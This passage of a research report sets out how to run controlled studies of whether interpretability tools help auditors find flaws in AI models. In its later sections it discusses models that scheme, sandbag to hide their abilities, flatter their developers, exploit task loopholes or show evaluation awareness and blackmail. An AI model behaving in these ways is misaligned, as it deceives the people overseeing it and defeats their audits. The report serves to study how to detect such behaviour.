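An auditor who has an hour and needs ten minutes to check each lead can follow six leads. If half of the leads are true, she has a 98% chance of finding a true one. If 5% are true, her chance is only 26%, and she may do better just chatting with the model. In one of the MATS team's tests, about 5% of the oracle's answers correctly explained why a model was about to backtrack and could not have been guessed from the text.

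Low accuracy is a good reason to postpone a user study when a check that needs no participants shows that the tool's output is mostly noise. The MATS team found the oracles' faults with this kind of check. But accuracy alone can't show that a tool is useful, because even a true explanation may have nothing to do with the flaw.

The objection fails for tools that people already use in safety audits. Anthropic's researchers have used natural language autoencoders to examine models before release, although many statements in the autoencoders' descriptions are false. If these descriptions are good enough to inform a judgement about whether a model is safe, they are good enough for an experiment on whether they improve that judgement. A company could reasonably call the tool too immature to test only if it also considered it too unreliable for audits.

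### When waiting should end

The immaturity objection can always be raised, because there will always be a newer tool with more room for improvement. Meanwhile, the models are improving too. In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote of the possibility of succeeding at interpretability before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". If that is the goal, researchers can't wait for the tools to stop changing before testing them.

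People who want to wait should therefore say what would change their minds. Several signs of readiness are observable before a full study:

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the model's internals | Give the tool activations from an unrelated prompt, or none, and see whether its answers get worse |
| Enough of the leads are true | Count true leads per hour on models with known flaws |
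| Outsiders can operate it | Watch about five people who did not build the tool complete routine tasks after fixed training |
| One version will last | Ask the builders to leave it unchanged until the study ends |
| People already rely on it | Look for it in audits that inform decisions about a model's release |

If auditors already rely on a tool in real audits, that should be enough reason to test it, because its errors already have consequences. By that standard, natural language autoencoders are ready for a controlled study of auditing. The version of activation oracles that the MATS team tried is not ready for reading a model's uncertainty. On questions about topics censored in China, for instance, an oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Neuron descriptions have done well in early accuracy tests, so the next step is to watch outsiders use them.

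If nobody relies on a tool yet, its builders could set a condition and a deadline for testing it. For example, they might promise to test their browser with auditors as soon as half its leads on planted flaws are true, and within a year regardless. If most of the leads are still false after a year, a full study may be a waste of money, but the builders should tell the laboratory's auditors how often the browser is wrong before the auditors use it on a real model.

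## How to run a controlled study with few expert users

A lab that wants to test a tool such as the SAE browser may find only about twenty qualified auditors. Twenty can be enough if each does many audits, but a study that small leaves little room for design mistakes.

*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek et al., 2025) reviewed 607 papers on explainable AI that included a user study. It reports that most of the studies fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or the use of placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The participants and tasks also had little in common with real users and their work. More studies of this kind would do little to show whether interpretability tools help auditors.

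### A precedent from software development

The best model for a study with few experts comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced programmers faster. The programmers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether to allow AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

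Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. They were wrong about the direction of the effect even after using the tools for many hours. An auditor's feeling that the browser helped her is therefore weak evidence that it did. The laboratory should still ask for her estimate, because a large gap between the benefit she reports and the measured benefit would be a warning.

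Becker and colleagues also used the programmers' forecasts to correct for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the correction reduced the estimated difference in time from 34% to 19%. A laboratory could make a similar correction by first giving every case to AI agents, which are much cheaper subjects, and using their success rate as a measure of difficulty.

The follow-up was larger but harder to interpret. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. Ten of them had taken part before, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably greater, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to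 take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened these problems.

An auditing study can avoid most of these problems. The laboratory can assign the cases, so auditors cannot hold any back, and it can let everyone use the same AI assistant throughout. Auditors then give up only the browser, and only for some of their audits.

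### Setting up the audits

Suppose auditors do the task from the earlier example, in which they have an hour to work out which of five similar chat models has a planted flaw. Each auditor does four audits with the browser, four without it, and two with a placebo version, in random order.

None of the auditors should have built the browser or trained the flawed models, and all of them should examine models for a living. If each of the 21 auditors does four hours of training and ten one-hour audits, the study takes 294 hours of their time. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $44,100, on top of the cost of preparing the models. Lower pay would not be worth the savings if it drove away the busiest experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns that incentives may strongly affect how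 well participants perform.

Becker and colleagues trained their programmers live and checked that each could carry out basic operations with the AI tool. Auditors need the same training and check for the browser, using practice models that don't appear in the study. They should get as much practice with the black-box tool. If they already use one of the tools every day and have never seen the other, the study will partly measure familiarity.

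The laboratory should give the four sound models in each set about as much extra training as the flawed one, but to instill a harmless trait, such as a fondness for cooking metaphors. Otherwise, an auditor could find the flawed model by looking for any trace of extra training.

Every audit stops after 60 minutes, whether or not the auditor has the browser. Reading feature labels therefore leaves her less time to question the models, as it would in a real audit with a deadline. The laboratory should use the same version of the AI assistant in every audit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing model versions because an update halfway through could change the results. The laboratory should also log what the assistant does. Without a log, the laboratory may credit the auditors with discoveries that the assistant made.

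Both conditions should also include a strong black-box tool, such as the text-completion tool that did best in *AuditBench*, so that the study measures what the browser adds beyond that tool.

### A placebo browser

Auditors might do better with the browser for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. Even a meaningless list of topics could remind them to ask about something new, and a placebo can test for this.

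In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with either useful explanations or placebo ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, but those with useful explanations scored higher.

A good placebo for the browser would show features from the original model, before anyone planted the flaw, as it reads the same conversation. The labels would fit the text, so they would look normal without revealing anything about what the later training changed. If auditors did equally well with this version, they could have got the useful information from the conversation itself. Features from an unrelated model, the decoys described earlier, would make a cruder placebo.

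With 21 auditors there would be only 42 placebo audits, and the difference between the placebo and the real browser would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large placebo effect. Auditors also have to agree beforehand that some sessions may show altered output, which could make them more suspicious of the browser than usual. The researchers can limit this suspicion by not revealing any answers until the study ends.

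### Scoring answers and confidence

At the end of each audit, the auditor names one model, says how likely she is to be right, and describes the flaw in a sentence or two. A computer can check the name, but people have to judge the description, and they should not know whether the auditor had the browser. She should therefore leave out her evidence, since mentioning a feature would reveal that she had it. The laboratory should set the marking rules before anyone starts, so that readers don't have to wonder whether it changed them later in a way that favoured the browser.

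The confidence ratings show whether the browser makes auditors too sure of themselves. If $c$ is the stated probability of being right, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score for an audit is

$$(c - y)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose auditors with the browser are right 70% of the time but always say they are 90% sure. Their average score is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. Auditors without the browser who are right half the time, and say so, also average 0.25. On this measure, overconfidence has used up the whole gain in accuracy. Whether that matters in practice depends on what happens next. If a colleague rechecks every answer, the accuracy counts for more, but if the laboratory releases a model whenever an auditor sounds sure, the overconfidence could be dangerous.

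### How many auditors

The laboratory first has to decide how large an uplift it wants to be able to detect. Suppose auditors succeed half the time without the browser, and a rise to 70% would justify adopting it. If every audit were independent of the others, the number needed in each condition would be

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

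where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with the browser. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the browser has no effect. The value $z_\beta = 0.84$ corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the uplift if it is real. With these numbers,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.21)}{0.20^2} \approx 90.2$$

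so the study needs about 91 audits per condition, or 182 in total.

Audits by the same person are not independent, because some auditors are better than others. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains how to allow for this in medical trials, where patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. Here, auditors correspond to hospitals and audits to patients. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two audits by the same person. A value of 0.1 means, roughly, that auditors' long-run success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 or 16 percentage points. The value of 0.1 is a guess, which a pilot would help to refine.

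If one group of auditors has the browser for all its audits and another group never has it, a few strong auditors in one group can distort the comparison. With $m = 8$ audits each, the required number rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1.7$$

to about 154 audits per condition. That takes 20 auditors in each group, or 40 altogether. If every auditor instead does four audits with the browser and four without, differences in skill largely cancel out. The factor becomes $1 - \rho = 0.9$, and the total falls to about 163 audits, which 21 people can do.

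The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on the same plan show:

| Eight audits per auditor | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, 50% to 70% | 40 |
| Everyone works both ways, 50% to 70% | 21 |
| The same, but the browser helps some people much more than others | 25 |
| The same as the 21-person study, but 50% to 60% | 87 |
| The same as the 21-person study, with a 0.5% significance level | 35 |

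The figure of 21 assumes that an auditor's results are as closely correlated across the two conditions as within one. If some auditors benefit much more than others, the correlation across conditions will be lower. Setting it to 0.05 gives the figure of 25. Arnup and colleagues also include a small-sample correction, which would add about two auditors to each figure.

In the fourth row, halving the uplift roughly quadruples the number of auditors needed to 87, and few laboratories could find that many. The earlier example study, with 20 auditors doing ten audits each, would have only about a 62% chance of detecting its hypothetical 15-point uplift. Even with 61 participants, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions out of 13.

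The last row follows *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends the stricter threshold for new claims about the effects of AI because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. That seems reasonable for a published claim that SAE browsers help auditors. A laboratory that is only deciding whether to use its browser next month could accept a higher risk of a false positive, since it can drop the browser later.

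### Carry-over

When the same people work both with and without the browser, one audit can affect the next. An auditor might see a feature labelled "flattery" in her third audit and then test for flattery in the fourth, when she doesn't have the browser. Her results without the browser would improve, and the study would underestimate the uplift. Lincroft and colleagues gave their two tools to separate groups to avoid this kind of transfer.

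Radiologists face a similar problem when they read the same scan with two imaging methods. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers present the scans in random order and often leave at least a month between two readings of one case, so that the radiologist is less likely to remember it. An auditor is unlikely to forget within a month that a model was secretly loyal to some government, so she should never see the same flaw twice. Instead, one auditor can examine a given set of models with the browser, and another can examine the same set without it.

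Random order is better than scheduling all the audits without the browser first, because it spreads the effects of practice over both conditions. Doing the audits without the browser first would prevent anything learned from the browser from affecting them, but auditors would have had more practice by the time they got the browser, and the effect of that practice could look like uplift. With random order, some carry-over will remain, and it will be hard to detect in the data. Each person's first audit is free of carry-over, but 21 first audits would estimate the uplift only to within about 40 percentage points.

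STREAM (ChemBio) notes that participants who know each other or work in the same place may discuss the task. This is almost unavoidable if the auditors all come from one safety team, so the laboratory should have colleagues look for different flaws in the same week and ask them at the end what they had heard from one another.

If carry-over seems likely to be severe, 40 auditors in separate groups are safer than 21 who each work in both conditions. Most laboratories can't recruit 40, however, and for them a study that slightly underestimates the uplift is acceptable if it is one they can run.

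### The flaws are a sample too

The calculation so far treats the auditors as a sample of the people who might use the browser, but it doesn't account for the planted flaws also being a sample of all the flaws a model might have. If the study uses eight flaws and the browser happens to be good at revealing three of them, the average will look impressive but may be a poor guide to how well the browser reveals other flaws.

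Suppose the uplift varies from flaw to flaw with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For $K$ flaws, this alone gives the average a standard error of

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{K}}$$

percentage points, which is 8.8 for eight flaws and 4.0 for forty. The ordinary noise in the 21-person study is about 7 points. With only eight flaws, the study would have less than an even chance of detecting an average uplift of 20 points, and recruiting more auditors would not reduce the part of the error that comes from the flaws.

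Testing variants of the same flaw adds less to a study's effective sample size than testing different flaws. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so a study that used all the models would have an effective sample size closer to 14 than to 56. The behaviours are also public, so an auditor who had read the paper could work through the list.

Radiology researchers have dealt with a shortage of expert participants for decades. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that treats both the radiologists and the patients as samples. In the paper's example, detecting a small difference in accuracy between two ways of displaying heart-area scans would take 170 cases with six radiologists and 213 with five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Adding cases can therefore make up for having fewer experts,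 but only down to a certain number of experts.

*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) points out that most standard formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and test items. For reaction-time experiments in psychology, it recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each. That number doesn't suit the audit study, because auditors couldn't do that many one-hour audits and a 20-point uplift is far larger than the effects psychologists usually look for in reaction times. But the laboratory can use the same approach and simulate thousands of studies with plausible results for its auditors and flaws, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often the analysis detects the uplift. The analysis should include variation among both auditors and flaws, as Lincroft and colleagues did for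 their participants and quiz questions.

### Committing to a plan

Before the first audit, the laboratory should publish a dated plan that specifies the main outcome, the analysis, the number of audits and the grounds for excluding an auditor. Without it, the researchers could look at accuracy, speed, confidence and the written descriptions, then report whichever favoured the browser. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 checklist for medical trials in which groups switch treatments, includes items on where the trial was registered and where others can read the protocol and analysis plan.

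*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also offers a template for stating the result. Filled in with invented numbers, it might read: "Among 21 professional auditors with an hour to pick the flawed model out of five, access to the SAE browser raised the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 34), compared with the same AI assistant and black-box tool alone." The template also includes a statement that any wider claim needs more evidence. Even this successful study would leave the size of the uplift very uncertain, so the confidence interval should appear in the same sentence as the headline figure.

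Some researchers think small studies shouldn't aim for statistical tests at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial of its protocol on volunteers and concludes that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors describing in detail how AI changes the way people work, partly because regulators and designers do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on the result. A laboratory with a new browser does have to make such a decision, about whether its auditors should spend their hours using it. Screen recordings from the 168 main audits are easy to collect and could still show why the browser helped or failed, but they can't replace the comparison.

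Many laboratories will not have 21 auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute to find models that hide their abilities. It acknowledges that one team and ten models are not enough to establish a detection rate. For studies with fewer than four radiologists, Hillis and Schartz recommend treating the cases as a sample but drawing conclusions only about the radiologists who took part. A laboratory with three auditors could do the same, and if those three do all its audits, it may not need results that apply to anyone else.

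Several laboratories could also run the same study with five auditors each and combine the results, provided they used the same models, tools and marking rules. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run randomised studies of how AI affects human performance. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, lists standard task libraries and versioned evaluation software among the emerging solutions. Whoever maintains a task library for auditing would have to hide from auditors the flaws they are meant to find, and replace those flaws once they became known.

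## Which results would change beliefs about interpretability and oversight

A study should change someone's mind about an interpretability tool only if its result would be much likelier if the tool helps than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes this precise. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the tool helps auditors and $R$ is the result of the study, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

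The odds that the tool helps, given the result, equal the odds before the study multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 1, the result is equally likely whether or not the tool helps, so it should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks.

### How far one study can move a belief

Suppose a researcher is 30% confident that the SAE browser helps auditors. A weak study would give a positive result with probability 0.6 if the browser helps and 0.1 if it doesn't. After a positive result, her confidence should be

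$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.72$$

A null result has probability 0.4 if the browser helps and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it should lower her confidence to 16%. A strong study would move her further in both directions, and a published success story would hardly move her at all:

| Evidence | Chance of a positive result if the browser helps | Chance if it doesn't | Belief after a positive result | Belief after none |
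|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success story | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 10% |
| Weak study | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% | 16% |
| Strong study | 0.85 | 0.05 | 88% | 6% |

These probabilities are invented. The first row assumes that researchers who choose their own examples would usually find an appealing one even if the tool helped nobody. Failing to find any such example after years of trying would therefore be more informative than finding another.

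The chance of a false positive depends on a study's design as well as its size. If the people marking the answers in the strong study knew which auditors had the browser, the chance of a positive result for a useless browser might rise from 0.05 to 0.25. A positive result would then raise the researcher's confidence to only 59%, less than a positive result from the weak study would.

What someone should believe after a result also depends on what they believed before it. A sceptic who gives the browser a 5% chance of helping should move to 47% after a positive result from the strong study. An enthusiast who starts at 70% should fall to 27% after a null result. Both should write down their probabilities before the study. Otherwise the enthusiast may decide afterwards that the interface was clumsy and a null result was likely all along.

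### What researchers have said would persuade them

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (December 2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to find evidence that would settle their disagreement about the field. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical, and Nanda was more hopeful. The sceptics wanted researchers to do something useful with mechanistic interpretability and compare it seriously with other methods, including playing with the model. They didn't mind funding methods that were not yet competitive, as long as researchers eventually made the comparison.

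One possible test was to explain why a chat model refuses a request. The explanation would have to support surprising predictions, for example by helping researchers write innocent-looking requests that the model firmly refuses. The sceptical side would have been "shocked and very impressed" by this, but less impressed by a partial explanation that inspired a new way around a model's safety training, unless simpler methods had failed to find it.

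The debate also included a likelihood ratio for a different hypothesis, that a particular model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The sceptical side doubted that interpretability could ever lower the estimated odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, because the scheme might be in a part of the model that nobody had explained, or might arise from parts that look harmless individually. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, lowering the odds by a factor of ten reduces this to about 2.4%, which may still be too high for a powerful system.

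Interpretability could provide much stronger evidence that a model is scheming than that it isn't, because it might lead researchers to an input that makes the model misbehave openly. This difference matters for user studies, which can measure fairly well whether a tool helps people find flaws but are much less informative about whether to trust a model in which the tool found nothing.

The participants didn't reach a consensus or find a crux, but Nanda's view of the field has changed. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he had moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his team prefer evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. They would learn less from an SAE feature that seems to represent evaluation awareness than from an experiment in which steering with a direction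 taken from evaluation prompts makes a model blackmail people more often.

Marks (2025) gave a condition that is easier to test in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He wants researchers to give a tool to an AI agent and measure whether the agent succeeds more often on a standard set of audits. He applied this condition to techniques that disturb a model's activations to make it reveal what it would normally hide. If they helped the agent, he wrote, he and his colleagues at Anthropic would probably use them to audit models before release.

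Richard Ngo replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead junior researchers to optimise someone else's proxy instead of trying to understand the problem. He would probably be more impressed by a theory that made powerful new predictions than by a higher success rate. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought this one could be good. He thought solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

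Unlike Marks and the participants in the 2023 debate, Fazl Barez includes human auditors in his conditions. His *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* is a research agenda for helping professionals such as doctors correct AI models. He judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong, and counts it as a failure if it makes people trust a wrong answer.

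### Ranking the possible results

The order below is this report's own argument, since nobody appears to have ranked these results by how much they should change beliefs. Higher-ranked results are those that would be surprising if the opposite view were right and that a laboratory could obtain within a year or two. Someone who cares less about speed could reasonably put the third or fifth result first.

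### 1. Outside experts find more than they would with the best black-box tools

If experts who had no part in building an internals-based tool found more hidden problems when they used it, the result would mainly affect people who think skilful questioning makes such tools unnecessary. It should surprise them, because they currently have good evidence for their view: black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*.

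A comparison with ordinary chat would be much less persuasive, because an interpretability tool can beat chat and still do worse than black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Their agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight of 16 with SAE features, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

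The size of the difference matters too. In a reply to Marks, Fabien Roger wrote that he cares much less about a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than about one that "obviously helps a ton". He wants test models whose flaws existing methods almost never find, and tools that almost always find them. Models that hide their abilities may suit this purpose, since black-box access was not enough to identify them in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

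Results with agents can't replace this one. Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that a tool might help an agent a lot by making up for its limited abilities, but help people only slightly because they could get the same result without it by working harder.

The closest precedent is Anthropic's blind auditing game, in which four teams looked for one model's hidden objective. With so few teams and only one model, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the teams. A larger study needs flaws that the auditors haven't heard of, and these take a long time to build. Marks estimates that the model in that game took 8 to 12 person-months to make and that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3. At that rate, one person would need one to two years to build eight new flaws.

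Even a clear success could have another explanation. The auditors may have had less practice with the black-box tools, or whoever trained the auditors may have hinted at the answer. Marks warns that most of the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis, so even an unintended hint could matter a lot.

The planted flaws may also have been unusually easy to see in the model's internals. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* describes a dilemma in building test models. If the builders can use only ordinary training, their models may be easier to read than a real schemer, but if they can use any method, they can design models to defeat the tools, which could make a good tool look useless.

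### 2. The tool makes auditors wrongly confident in a flawed model

If a study found that auditors approved more flawed models with an interpretability tool than without it, the many people who assume that an imperfect tool can at worst waste an auditor's time should change their minds. The result should also worry supporters who want to use such tools when deciding whether to release models. It ranks second because it would change the practical advice from using the tool cautiously to keeping it out of release decisions.

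The five-model task can't fully test for this, because auditors know that one of the models is flawed. Researchers would need to give auditors one model at a time, some flawed and some sound, and ask whether each is fit for release. They should then report the two kinds of error separately, as these invented results for 100 models show:

| | Flawed models approved (of 10) | Sound models held back (of 90) | Correct decisions |
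|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 | 27 | 70% |
| With the tool | 5 | 9 | 86% |

The tool raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the number of dangerous models that get through also rises by two. If a paper reported only accuracy, this result would look like a success.

Tools that describe activations in English may well give people false confidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that their value for oversight depends on whether a person can tell a true description from a false one, and that training doesn't reward this. It quotes other researchers who found so many false claims in such descriptions that they had little confidence in the claims they couldn't check. Auditors might be just as careful, or they might believe a fluent paragraph because part of it is obviously right. In an earlier experiment, a chart based on activations seemed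 to raise people's trust in a chatbot, but there was no evidence that it helped them predict the chatbot's behaviour.

The main alternative explanation is that the tool makes auditors less cautious in general. In the table, they approve more models, both flawed and sound, which could happen if the tool just reassures them. The laboratory might fix that by telling auditors to demand more evidence before approving any model. If the tool instead misleads them, their confidence ratings should also become worse at separating flawed models from sound ones, and that instruction would be less likely to help.

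### 3. The benefit holds for behaviours that arose naturally

A tool that is excellent at finding planted flaws could still be useless on real ones. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones, and Marks thinks it will eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence comes from model organisms.

Bayes' rule can show how much this doubt matters. Suppose the hypothesis is now that the browser helps with *natural* flaws, again with 30% confidence. Assume that a browser that helps with natural flaws also helps with planted ones, and that half of the browsers that don't help with natural flaws still help with planted ones. In the strong study, which uses planted flaws, a browser that is useless on natural flaws would get a positive result with probability

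$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.45$$

A positive result on planted flaws would therefore raise confidence only from 30% to about 45%, compared with 88% for the original hypothesis. A positive result on natural flaws would avoid this problem, so people who distrust model organisms should find it more convincing than any number of successes on planted flaws.

It might also change the comparison with black-box tools, because planted flaws can make those look too good as well. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent with the text-completion tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of models, which had learned them from documents in the same plain format that the tool asks models to continue. Another model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a black-box tool made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked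 at Anthropic. A flaw that arose by accident in a much larger training process may not produce such useful clues.

Auditors' answers are hard to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers know a model's hidden objective only if they planted it, and production models have no planted objective. Marks suggests using models that companies have already released and scoring auditors on problems that users later discovered, such as the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Professional auditors already know about these cases, so a study with people would need obscure ones, perhaps from early versions that a company never released.

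Such a study would favour faults with visible symptoms, since users noticed them. A positive result might therefore not apply to a model that is good at hiding its intentions. Greenblatt's largest concern about Marks's proposal was similar. Current models are often bad at concealing secret aims, so behavioural tests are very effective on them, but he does not expect those tests to work on the systems that worry him most. This result ranks third because suitable cases are scarce and the scoring is uncertain, although it would be closer to real oversight than the first.

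### 4. A person working with an agent beats the agent alone

Some people think that the question of human users will soon be irrelevant because agents will do all the auditing. They should reconsider if agents with a human partner find more flaws than agents alone. But this would only be a result about interpretability if the tool contributed to the difference, so a study would need four groups. With invented success rates, the results might be:

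| | Without the browser | With the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50% | 55% |
| Person and agent | 60% | 75% |

The person adds 10 percentage points without the browser and 20 with it. The extra 10 points would be evidence that the browser makes human judgement more valuable, perhaps because a person recognises an important feature label that the agent ignores, as the agent in *AuditBench* sometimes did. If the person instead added 10 points in both columns, the case for involving people would be just as good, but it would not depend on the browser.

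The person might contribute only extra time. Researchers could test this by giving the agent working alone a larger budget, equal to an hour of the auditor's pay. That money can buy a lot of computation, so the agent might catch up.

A positive result could also become outdated quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools. This result ranks below the first three because laboratories would have to repeat the study with each new generation of agents. If agents did just as well alone, tool builders should design for agents.

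### 5. Findings change a deployment decision for the better

People who run or regulate AI companies would be persuaded by evidence that a finding from a model's internals led to a better decision about whether or how to release the model. They may not care how many planted flaws auditors find. Better release decisions are close to the whole purpose of oversight, but this evidence ranks only fifth because it would be slow to collect and hard to interpret.

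Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness shows part of the difficulty. It repaired an evaluation, which could lead to a better decision but is not itself a decision. The evidence also needed interpretation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it commit blackmail. A release committee would have to decide which steered version best predicted the model's behaviour in use.

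A company could make its evidence more convincing by having the committee record each decision twice, first based on all the black-box evidence and again after seeing the findings from the model's internals. If the committee changed its mind in three of 40 decisions, the company would know which cases to examine. The company could repeat the process with old models whose problems are now known, using committee members who had not worked on them.

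Three changed decisions are too few to estimate how often the tool improves a decision. It is also hard to tell whether a change was for the better. If the company delays a model and repairs it, nobody sees what the original version would have done. The committee might have found the problem a week later with ordinary tests, or it might become more cautious whenever it receives a second report of any kind. Some committees could receive a second black-box report instead, to rule out the last possibility. One well-documented case is still enough to refute the belief that internals-based findings never affect real decisions.

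### 6. People without specialist training gain as well

The final result would be that people who know little about neural networks also get better at catching a model's mistakes. This would challenge the view that only a few specialists can use these tools to oversee AI. In Barez's example, a medical model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in the patient's age group. The explanation reveals this assumption, and the doctor knows that it doesn't fit this patient. She can reject the diagnosis without understanding how the explanation was produced.

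The example is hypothetical, but the agenda's measures (how often experts catch errors and how efficiently they make decisions) would suit a controlled study. The comparison group should receive an ordinary written explanation from the same model, which would serve as a placebo. The model's diagnosis should be wrong in many of the cases, so that doctors can't do well just by following it.

This result ranks last because it would provide little evidence about whether the tools help auditors at AI companies. Beginners have more room to improve, and they might learn from a tool only what an auditor already knows. But the result could matter a great deal to a hospital or small regulator without interpretability researchers that must decide whether to rely on someone else's model.
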